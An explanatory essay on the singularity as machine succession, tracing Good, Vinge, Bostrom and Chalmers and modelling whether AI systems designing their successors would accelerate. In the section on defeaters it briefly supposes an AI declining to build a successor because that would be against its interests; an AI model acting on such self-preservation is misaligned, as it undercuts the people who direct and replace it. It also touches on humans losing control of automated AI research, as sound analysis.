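# The Singularity as machine succession: intelligences that design their successors, and how far they can be predicted

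## What does "the Singularity" mean, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity, usually shortened to "the Singularity", is a hypothetical event in which someone builds a machine more intelligent than any human, and such machines then advance technology in our place. More narrowly, it is the point at which an intelligence greater than ours takes over the design of later intelligences. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the idea in 1965, and Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, named it in the 1980s. People have since used the name for the general acceleration of technology, the arrival of superhuman machines, or a date beyond which nobody can predict the future, so two people who disagree about whether the Singularity is coming may well be arguing about different events.

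A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in nearly this sense in *Predictions from Philosophy* (1997), where it meant a system that drastically outperforms the best living humans in every way, including in science, wisdom and social skill. He did not require a particular material, so the system could be a simulated neural network or brain tissue grown outside the skull.

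A *successor* is a new or rewritten system designed mainly by an earlier AI system rather than by people. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then do the next round of improving. The process can happen at any pace, and each round could bring a smaller gain than the last. An *intelligence explosion* happens if the process speeds up and carries machine ability far beyond the human level. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, classifies such explosions by what the AI systems would have to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

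### From von Neumann to Vinge

In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how fast technology was changing human life. He had had it with his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who died in 1957. The change appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. This is the earliest known mention of a singularity in technology, and it does not involve thinking machines. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity* and remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind.

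Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, introduced the machine to this idea. His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected the machine to design better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

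In 1983 Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, they will reach a transition like the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He then used the idea in fiction. According to the Long Now Foundation, the stories in his *Across Realtime* follow characters who sit out a stretch of history sealed inside devices called bobbles, and come out to find that civilisation and everybody else have gone. The book's mystery is what happened to everybody else.

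Vinge made the idea famous with a lecture in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium with NASA among its sponsors. In the abstract of the original version, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* traces the popularity of the idea to this essay and then to the writings of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

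Vinge also named four ways it could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought it very likely that joining people to computers was an easier route than building AI alone. Machine succession is therefore only one version of his event, in which the greater intelligence is artificial and people no longer do the designing.

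### Why superhuman intelligence and not fast progress

Vinge opened his 1993 essay by noting that technology was accelerating, but he argued that acceleration alone would not amount to a Singularity. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, he argued, we would get a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbs.

His reason is clearest in his sketch of a world where the event never happens. In that world, hardware improves until the early 2000s and then levels off, because nobody can automate the design work that further improvement needs. People have some very powerful machines and what looks for a while like a golden age, but progress is over. Human designers are the bottleneck, and removing it takes a better designer rather than faster hardware.

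Vinge's favorite comparison was with evolution. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection does. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could test them faster still would differ from us as we differ from other animals. In this comparison, speed comes from intelligence, which is why Vinge included intelligence in his definition.

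In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on the essay from a dozen or so writers. In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, neither of which includes a growth rate: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and once it exists, progress will take forms that people understand less well than past advances. He agreed with Bostrom, one of the commentators, that even nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) would not bring a singularity without superintelligence, because tools and design problems would become too complex and progress would level off.

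Vinge did not think the Singularity was certain either. He offered a mock law for the case where it never happens: the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of that power adds the same fixed amount. In a September 1998 message in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called the bet foolish. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff, meaning a sudden jump to superhuman intelligence (a soft takeoff is a gradual one). The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because engineers never learn to manage complexity.

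### What a singularity is in mathematics

The function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1, 1,000 at x = 0.001, and a million at x = 0.000001. At x = 0 the function has no value, because division by zero has no answer. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

A quantity can grow over time in the same way, which is called hyperbolic growth. Suppose its size after t years is 1/(10 − t). It starts at 0.1 and takes five years to double. The next doubling takes two and a half years, and the one after that takes a year and a quarter. Since 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to exactly 10, the quantity doubles infinitely many times within ten years.

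Exponential growth is different, although people often confuse the two, because it never reaches infinity at any date. A quantity of size 2^t, with t in years, doubles every year. It reaches 1,024 after ten years and roughly 10^30 after a hundred, which is enormous but still finite. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is exponential, so extrapolating it cannot produce a mathematical singularity.

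Hyperbolic curves do turn up in real data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that an equation of the 1/x type described world population well from the year 1 to 1958. Their equation reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is the middle of next month, November 2026. But population growth slowed decades ago, and the equation stopped being a good description. An essay from the Institute for Advanced Study makes the general point about physics that when a prediction leads to a division by zero, new laws or regularities are sure to set in, and the singularity is only a hint of that.

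Vinge wanted the word to convey this failure of the model. In general relativity, the known laws break down at the singularity at the centre of a black hole and can no longer predict what happens. Vinge explained in 1998 that he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness. He rather liked "the transcendence" as a substitute, apart from its religious connotations.

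### One word, several ideas

In the 1998 exchange, Bostrom distinguished at least three things that people might mean by "the Singularity". Verticality is technological development so fast that its graph looks vertical. Superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human. Unpredictability is the claim that people cannot know what comes afterwards, which is much stronger than the claim that they happen not to know. Bostrom asked whether there would have been a singularity if the first two came true but Unpredictability failed. He granted that the question was purely verbal, but said that people would talk past each other without an answer. Vinge replied that Verticality was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He cared more about Unpredictability, which drew most of the objections he received.

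Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published *The Spike*, a book on the subject, reported a different classification of the term's meanings, by the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg. In Sandberg's Transcension, people turn themselves into something more than human and unknowable. His Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is a date after which the world becomes too strange to follow. It is close to Bostrom's Unpredictability, but it describes only our ignorance, not what the world is like. His Inflexion Point is the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Two people can therefore both say that the Singularity is coming when one expects this slowdown and the other expects an intelligence explosion.

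Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made that kind of conflict the main point of a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, where he sorted the field into three schools. The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The Intelligence Explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, holds that smarter minds will make still smarter minds.

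The views support one another in these mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Strong Accelerating Change is the claim that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. But anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts both of the other strong views. The strong Event Horizon view is that such forecasts are impossible. The strong Intelligence Explosion view is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so the old curve no longer holds.

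The distinction still matters in practice. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that we are in the singularity now. He described it as one exponential curve without a single decisive tipping point, which is Accelerating Change. An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, and on Vinge's definition it would count only if superhuman intelligence were already here. Broderick's usage is closest to machine succession. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the edge of the Singularity comes when a human-level machine "takes charge of its own development".

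### Does the argument need the word?

The term has so many meanings that one might drop it, as a philosophical critique from 2023 recommends. The critique targets "singularitarianism", the view that a technological singularity is likely soon and that people should act now to make it beneficial or at least harmless. It presents a trilemma, an argument that leaves the opponent three bad options: "singularity" has its literal mathematical sense, is a metaphor, or is meaningless.

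The critic argues that a literal singularity is an artefact of an equation and will probably never occur in nature. This is right, but few people hold the position it attacks. In the literal version, machines double their own speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, so that their speed becomes infinite after four years. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this case in 2010 and accepted that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed. He needed only machines far beyond the human level, reached fairly quickly, which does not require infinite speed. The critic thinks that Chalmers is trying to use both the literal and the metaphorical sense, and must choose between admitting that nobody will ever observe a literal singularity in nature and facing the objections to using the word as a metaphor.

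The critic has a better case if the word is a metaphor for runaway exponential progress. Growth in nature tends to follow an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. Its formula is L/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))), where L is the ceiling, k the rate of growth and x₀ the midpoint. Early on, such a curve looks the same as an exponential, so data on past progress fit both and can't show that growth will run away. This is a serious objection to arguments that rest on extended trend lines, as Kurzweil's do.

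The critic's objection that technology must level off does much less damage to the argument about machine succession, which depends on how high the ceiling is. Well before the midpoint x₀, the logistic formula is close to L·e^(−k·x₀)·e^(kx), where L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate. Early data can therefore determine only k and the combined factor L·e^(−k·x₀). A low ceiling with an early midpoint can produce the same early curve as a high ceiling with a late one, so the data can't show where growth will level off. A ceiling below human ability in machine design would rule out succession, but one far above it would leave room for many generations of machines, each designing the next.

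If, as the remaining option has it, the word means nothing, then claims that contain it are untestable, but the argument about succession doesn't need the word. People could check the claim "An AI system will do most of the design work on a more capable AI system" against a laboratory's records. Good made his case using the term "intelligence explosion" instead. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a draft book chapter, notes that "technological singularity" has come to mean many things and discusses only the intelligence explosion. The critic also accepts that machines with superhuman intelligence might arrive even if the concept of the Singularity fails.

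So the word is unnecessary, and it can mislead. Its black hole metaphor makes it easy to assume that superhuman machines must be unpredictable, which general relativity gives no reason to believe. Bostrom observed in the 1990s that "we can't know anything at all" about superintelligence is itself a philosophical thesis, and that anyone who holds it needs to argue for it.

### The claims behind the word

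The idea of the Singularity as machine succession combines three claims. The first is that a machine more intelligent than people would take over the design of later machines. The second, from Good, is that such a machine would be the last one humans need to build. The third, the unpredictability claim, is that people cannot describe or forecast beforehand what follows the creation of superintelligence.

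Each can be true without the others. Machines might take over their own design while people, knowing the machines' goals, forecast the broad results quite well. A superintelligence might baffle everyone yet never design a successor, because its owners forbid it or because it is already close to the limit of what is possible. A machine that never improved on itself could still make every other invention people want, so it would be the last one they need to build. And machines might design many generations of successors while people still had to build something themselves, such as a way to control those machines.

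## Why would a machine smarter than its makers take over the design of its successors?

The claim that a machine more intelligent than people would take over the design of later machines rests on a very short argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, and he gave his reasoning in two sentences. As a list of steps, it runs like this:

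1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than the people who designed it.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine can do the same, and so can every machine after it.
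6. The machines do what they can do, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good stated the definition, the remark about design and the conclusion, but left the rest of the argument implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this includes the assumption that the design step can be repeated.

Good also assumed that people would build the first machine. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because having children is an easier way to make a human brain. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. This cost estimate is a guess, and the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

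### Three gaps in the argument

Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but no single person designs a modern machine. An advanced AI chip depends on engineers at Nvidia, who design it, at TSMC, who make it, and at ASML, who build the equipment that prints its circuits. A machine could be more capable than any one of these people and still be less capable than all of them working together.

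Suppose a company with a thousand engineers builds a machine that can do the work of ten. The machine outperforms any single engineer, but it adds only 1% to the company's capacity, so people would still do nearly all the design work on its successor. A hundred copies of the machine would match the thousand engineers if the work divides evenly and the company can pay for the computers.

Good (1962) had already made most of this reply in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He expected machines to exchange information directly and act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members have to talk. In a note to the same essay, he also worried that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can grow too large, though he thought there were better explanations for the facts that suggested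 this. Still, the reply adds to the 1965 argument the premise that many machines can share design work without getting in one another's way.

A machine that could design a better one also might not do so. A designer needs time, materials, money for experiments and permission from whoever owns the laboratory. Good dealt with only one obstacle, the refusal of a machine in a science fiction story to design its replacement because it would lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment.

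The last gap in the argument is that "better" could mean better at something other than design. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than its engineers do, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) raises the question of whether that makes it more intelligent than they are. The answer doesn't matter for Good's argument, because AlphaZero cannot design anything. If an ultraintelligent machine built a successor that was superb at mathematics but no better at design, the chain would stop there. Each machine has to be better at designing machines that are themselves better at design. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's definition of recursive self-improvement includes this condition, since it requires a gain in the capacity to improve and not only in performance on tasks.

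### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part of it is false. He used *AI* for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

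1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Here "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a *defeater* is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

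Chalmers gave two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, as far as biologists can tell, so if people learn to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce human behavior, the simulation will be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument gives a date, but in 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 above one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

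The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers required an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible in any obvious way, since getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, as researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

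This premise has held up well since 2010. Developers built the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 by extending one method, and each was much more capable than the last. Forethought estimates that each step took about a thousand times more *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Chalmers saw little reason to believe that such a method would run out exactly at the human level, because it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

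### The proportionality thesis

The premise that AI+ leads to AI++ restates Good's argument. It depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

To see how it works, let G(x) be the design ability of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest design ability that x can give to a system it creates. For any two systems a and b with G(a) greater than G(b), the thesis requires that

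G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose human ability is 1 and the best machine people can build has an ability of 1.1. This machine is 10% better at design than people are, so the best machine it can build must be at least 10% better than the best people can build. Its ability is therefore at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The next machine reaches at least 1.331, and after n generations the ability is at least 1.1ⁿ. It passes 100 times the human level by the 49th generation.

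In this example, the thesis only has to hold for 49 generations, within one type of system that people know how to start. Chalmers noted that a system with much lower overall intelligence than a human could also start the process, if it could design a better system that could do the same. In practice, he thought humans were the clearest example of a system with this ability.

This version also deals with the gap in the word "better". Chalmers argued that it doesn't require a single thing called intelligence that humans and machines have in different amounts, which some people doubt exists. G can be any capacity that helps a system create systems with more of the same capacity, and programming ability is a plausible candidate. A second capacity, H, is whatever people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H, then H will grow along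 with G. Growth in G is enough for machines to take over the design of machines, but whether the result matters to anyone outside the industry depends on H.

However, Chalmers defined AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent individual, so the first AI+ could still be a worse designer than the company of a thousand engineers that built it. His formal argument can easily be adapted to this case, because it starts from whatever created the first machine in the series. If that creator is a company, the series starts only when a machine or group of machines designs better than the whole company. The reasoning is the same, but the series starts later.

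Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in this part of the argument, but his support for it is weak. He pointed out that Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance, even though the difference in their abilities was relatively small. This example shows that a small gain in ability can make an enormous difference once, but not that the gain will repeat for 49 generations, each starting from a harder problem than the last.

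Whether the thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure ability. If ability doubles with every generation, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, its logarithm in base 2 rises from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. On the logarithmic scale, the same machines improve by 100%, then 50%, then 33%, so the thesis fails. Chalmers conceded that almost any measure can be rescaled like this, and he restricted the argument to measures that match our ordinary sense of intelligence. That is reasonable, but there is no agreed measure that covers the range from a mouse to a superintelligence.

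Arguments support the first two premises, but the last rests mostly on an assumption that seems plausible. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the published objections to the intelligence explosion, starting with doubts about its growth assumptions. The most serious doubt is that each generation might bring a smaller improvement than the one before, which is an empirical question.

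### What could stop the process

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups, including structural and correlation obstacles. Structural obstacles would stop any capacity from amplifying itself for long. Intelligence might have a limit near the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink. Correlation obstacles would let a capacity amplify itself but improve few other abilities. For example, machines might become extraordinarily good at programming without getting better at science or at making peace.

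Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. The capacity exists, but nobody uses it. Chalmers divided them further:

- *Situational defeaters* are unfavorable circumstances. A war or a technological disaster could end the research, or the process could run short of energy or money. Most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of some resource.
- *Motivational defeaters* are a lack of will or a contrary will. People might not want to build AI or AI+, or governments might prevent it by law or by force. An AI+ might also be disinclined to create a successor, either because people designed it that way or because it concludes that a successor would be against its interests.

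He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely of all the obstacles. Making their absence a condition let him infer what a machine will do from what it can do, but it also weakened his conclusion from "superintelligence will come" to "superintelligence will come unless something or someone stops it."

Vinge thought people would not stop machines from taking over the design of their successors, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a good reason to expect companies to hand design work to machines as soon as the machines do it better or more cheaply. It is weaker as a prediction about governments, which can sometimes agree on limits when each can check what the others are doing. It also doesn't apply to the machines' own motives.

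### Why more intelligence should mean better design

Vinge's comparison of human thought with natural selection partly supplies the support that Chalmers did not give for the proportionality thesis. In evolution, Vinge wrote, "the world acts as its own simulator", but a person can imagine a bridge, see that it would fall, and change the design before building it. A machine that ran such simulations much faster could reject thousands of bad designs while a human engineer was still thinking about one.

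The simulation analogy explains why thinking helps with design and why faster thinking helps more, but Good and Chalmers had more than speed in mind. Vinge distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a mind of human quality that runs very fast, from *strong superhumanity*, a mind of higher quality. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would ever add up to a human insight. Chalmers, too, did not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. Machines in the analogy differ from people only in speed, so it supports only the case for weak superhumanity.

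Weak superhumanity, meaning a mind of ordinary human talent that runs much faster, might be enough for machines to take over most design work, since such a mind could finish a year's thinking in a day. But design also requires testing. A simulation is only as good as the designer's knowledge of the world, and researchers cannot fully work out on paper what a new AI system will be able to do. Smaller trial runs give them some evidence in advance, but they still have to train the full system on real chips and wait for the training to finish. In this respect, AI research resembles natural selection more than bridge building does.

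### One machine, its successor or a whole laboratory

"The machine takes over" can describe three different arrangements, and Good had a version of each in 1962. He suggested that people could let a machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger, or could teach a machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He also described linked machines that work together so closely that whether they count as one machine or several is a matter of definition.

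In *self-rewriting*, the version most familiar from fiction, a single system changes its own program, becomes more capable and uses its new ability to change the program again. In *successor design*, the old system stays as it is and designs a separate new one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts both as recursive self-improvement. The difference matters for a machine's motives, since a successor may replace the system that designed it.

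In automated research, some systems propose experiments, others write the code, and others run the tests and judge the results. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for a population of AI systems that collectively designs the next generation without human direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement that includes humans alongside AI agents, automated evaluators and computers, and notes that it need not involve any AI that rewrites itself.

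Automated research is much closer to how companies build AI today. A large language model consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights. A training program runs huge amounts of data through the model, adjusting the weights a little each time to improve the model's answers. Training takes months on thousands of chips, and the weights normally stay fixed afterward while people use the model. Even a very capable model could not make itself more intelligent by editing its weights directly, because nobody knows which numbers to change.

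Developers improve the pipeline that produces AI models by writing better training code, collecting better data, designing new tests and buying more chips. Hundreds of people each do a small part of this work, and AI systems can take it over one task at a time. This is also successor design, because the pipeline produces a new model, but no single system designs that successor.

This arrangement removes the problem of the single person and the thousand engineers, because the comparison is now between a group of machines and a group of people. A large number of fairly good machine researchers working day and night could be enough, even if none of them is cleverer than the cleverest person. But there may be no clear moment of takeover. People might go from writing most of the code to checking it, and then to choosing among the machines' proposals, without ever deciding to hand over the design.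 *Superintelligence Strategy* compares controlling such a process to steering a large institution that can drift away from its mission.

It also makes the claim harder to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that neither progress in one component nor AI doing a growing share of a laboratory's work is enough to show that improvement sustains itself. AI systems might write nearly all the code while people still choose every research direction, and those choices might be the limit on progress. Anyone who says that machines have taken over has to say which parts of the work people still do and how much depends on those parts.

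### How long each round would take

AI could improve more than a laboratory's software. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought describe three feedback loops, each of which could make AI more capable and so speed up the loop's next round.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the training algorithms, the data and the methods for getting more out of a finished model. The better software produces more capable AI systems, which then improve the software again. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Some improvements are much faster because they don't require a new model, and developers could make and test a few of them within a day.

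The chip technology loop covers the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips help even if the software stays the same, because developers can train larger models and run more copies of them, which is like hiring more researchers. An early sign of this loop is the wave of research on AI for chip design, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces to a reinforcement learning method from 2020. A factory can start to print a new design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference to the world's supply. Forethought notes that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, and uses this as a rough guide to how long it would take to print as many chips as already exist. If a new technology requires new printing equipment, factories have to install it first.

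In the chip production loop, robots and AI systems would increase the number of chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories. The additional chips would be used to train AI systems that design better robots. This loop is the slowest because a chip factory takes years to build.

Forethought expects AI to automate software work first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can produce the data they need to automate it by observing their own staff. Chip research is harder to learn from outside, because specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another directly, and experiments with new hardware are physical. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI. The earlier loops would probably keep running after the later ones start, since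 new chips make new software improvements possible. Machines might therefore design their successors' software for years while people still design and make the chips.

These delays limit how suddenly a takeover could happen. At three months per generation, the 49 generations in the example above would take more than twelve years. If each generation were twice as good at design as the last, it would take seven generations, or 21 months, to pass 100 times the human level. Forethought considers a jump from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely now, because training takes time and computing power is limited. But more efficient software or faster chips could shorten training from today's three months.

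## Would each generation improve the next by enough to keep the process going?

Machines could take over the design of their successors and still make too little progress for an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine is 10% better at design than its makers, the next is 5% better than the first, the one after that is 2.5% better than the second, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. However many generations follow, no machine will be more than about 21% better at design than the people who built the first one.

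The first of the three claims behind the Singularity is that machines would take over the design of later machines. Whether this process keeps going depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last and how much each improvement speeds up the research that follows.

### Doublings after two years, one year and six months

The most extreme case is the literal singularity, in which computers keep doubling their own speed, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky described it in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", which Chalmers quotes. Chalmers added the assumption that each new machine is also 10% more intelligent, so intelligence also passes every finite level within the four years.

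The infinity comes from assuming that every doubling takes two *subjective* years, as experienced by the sped-up researchers. This requires that the work never gets harder and that all of it speeds up along with the researchers. By the twentieth cycle, they would have to design, build and install a new generation of computers in about two minutes. If each cycle included a three-month training run that nobody could shorten, no cycle could take less than three months, and growth would eventually become an ordinary exponential.

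Hanson questioned the assumption on a mailing list in November 1996, pointing out that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered that a "recursive Moore's Law" would outrun any task, however its difficulty grew. Hanson (1996), in a message with the same title, replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why it would double every two subjective years.

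Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) returned to the argument on the same list two years later. Hanson tested it against history. If the pace of hardware progress depends on how much thinking humanity does, it should have risen with population, but population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computers. If it depends on the number of hardware researchers, hiring twice as many should halve the doubling time, and he didn't think anyone expected that.

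Yudkowsky conceded that endless doubling at a fixed subjective pace "is not justified". He had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and he still thought machines able to speed up research would break with the human pace of progress. Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why such a loop would produce exponential growth, but not an explosion.

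### A model in which the work gets harder

A more realistic model lets each doubling of AI software's effectiveness take more work than the last. It uses the *returns to research*, r, which is the number of times effectiveness doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Let S be the software's effectiveness and R the total research effort so far, both equal to 1 at the start.

1. Software depends on past research according to S = R^r.
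2. AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as effective does research twice as fast, so R grows at a rate proportional to S.
3. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
4. The researchers are also twice as fast as they were during the previous doubling. The time each doubling takes is therefore 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

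If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time to ten doublings (1,024 times) | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 5.8 years | Growth speeds up and reaches infinity after 7.7 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Growth stays exponential |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 24.6 years | Growth slows down but never stops |

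With r at 1.25, each doubling takes 74% more research than the last, but growth still speeds up because the researchers become 100% faster. To rule out an explosion, an objector therefore has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the machines improve, not just that it grows.

Even in the bottom row, where r is 0.8 and growth fades, software becomes a thousand times more effective within 25 years. An r below 1 rules out acceleration, but machines could still end up far beyond the human level.

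Economists use a slightly fuller version. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines r as λ/β, where λ measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The simple model sets λ at 1, so twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but in practice they might duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 2^(β − λ), or about 0.93, times as long as the last, so a 12-month doubling is followed by doublings of 11.2 and 10.4 months. Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ.

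### Recalcitrance and chain reactions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the same problem into a formula:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If machines do all the design work and optimization power grows in proportion to their intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, as in the model with r = 1. Faster growth requires recalcitrance to fall or optimization power to grow faster than intelligence.

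Someone still has to estimate both quantities in the formula, so it is not evidence of an explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad, a philosopher, finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance too weak to support such growth. Bostrom suggested, for example, that people could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a brain by simplifying it, or make a machine more capable by giving it a whole library to read. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible, but they could easily run out after a few steps. Bostrom himself expected improvements to brain emulations to reach diminishing returns.

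In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the first nuclear reactor to explain the question, while warning that he was not arguing from analogy. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised k to 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

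The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. A loop's speed therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it returns, which is why the quick software loop matters so much in arguments about a sudden explosion.

Yudkowsky then asked what returns would come from *cognitive reinvestment*, which means using better thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. If the returns were far below 1, the process would die out. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so a machine that spends w units of work on improving itself might get back only log(w). If w is one million, the return is about 13.8 units (using the natural logarithm), and adding these to the next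 investment raises the next return by only about 0.00001.

A value slightly above 1 would give what Yudkowsky called an intelligence combustion. The world economy has behaved roughly like this for decades, growing exponentially as people reinvest what they produce. Yudkowsky cautiously attributed this view to Hanson, who expected machine intelligence to make the economy double every one to twelve months.

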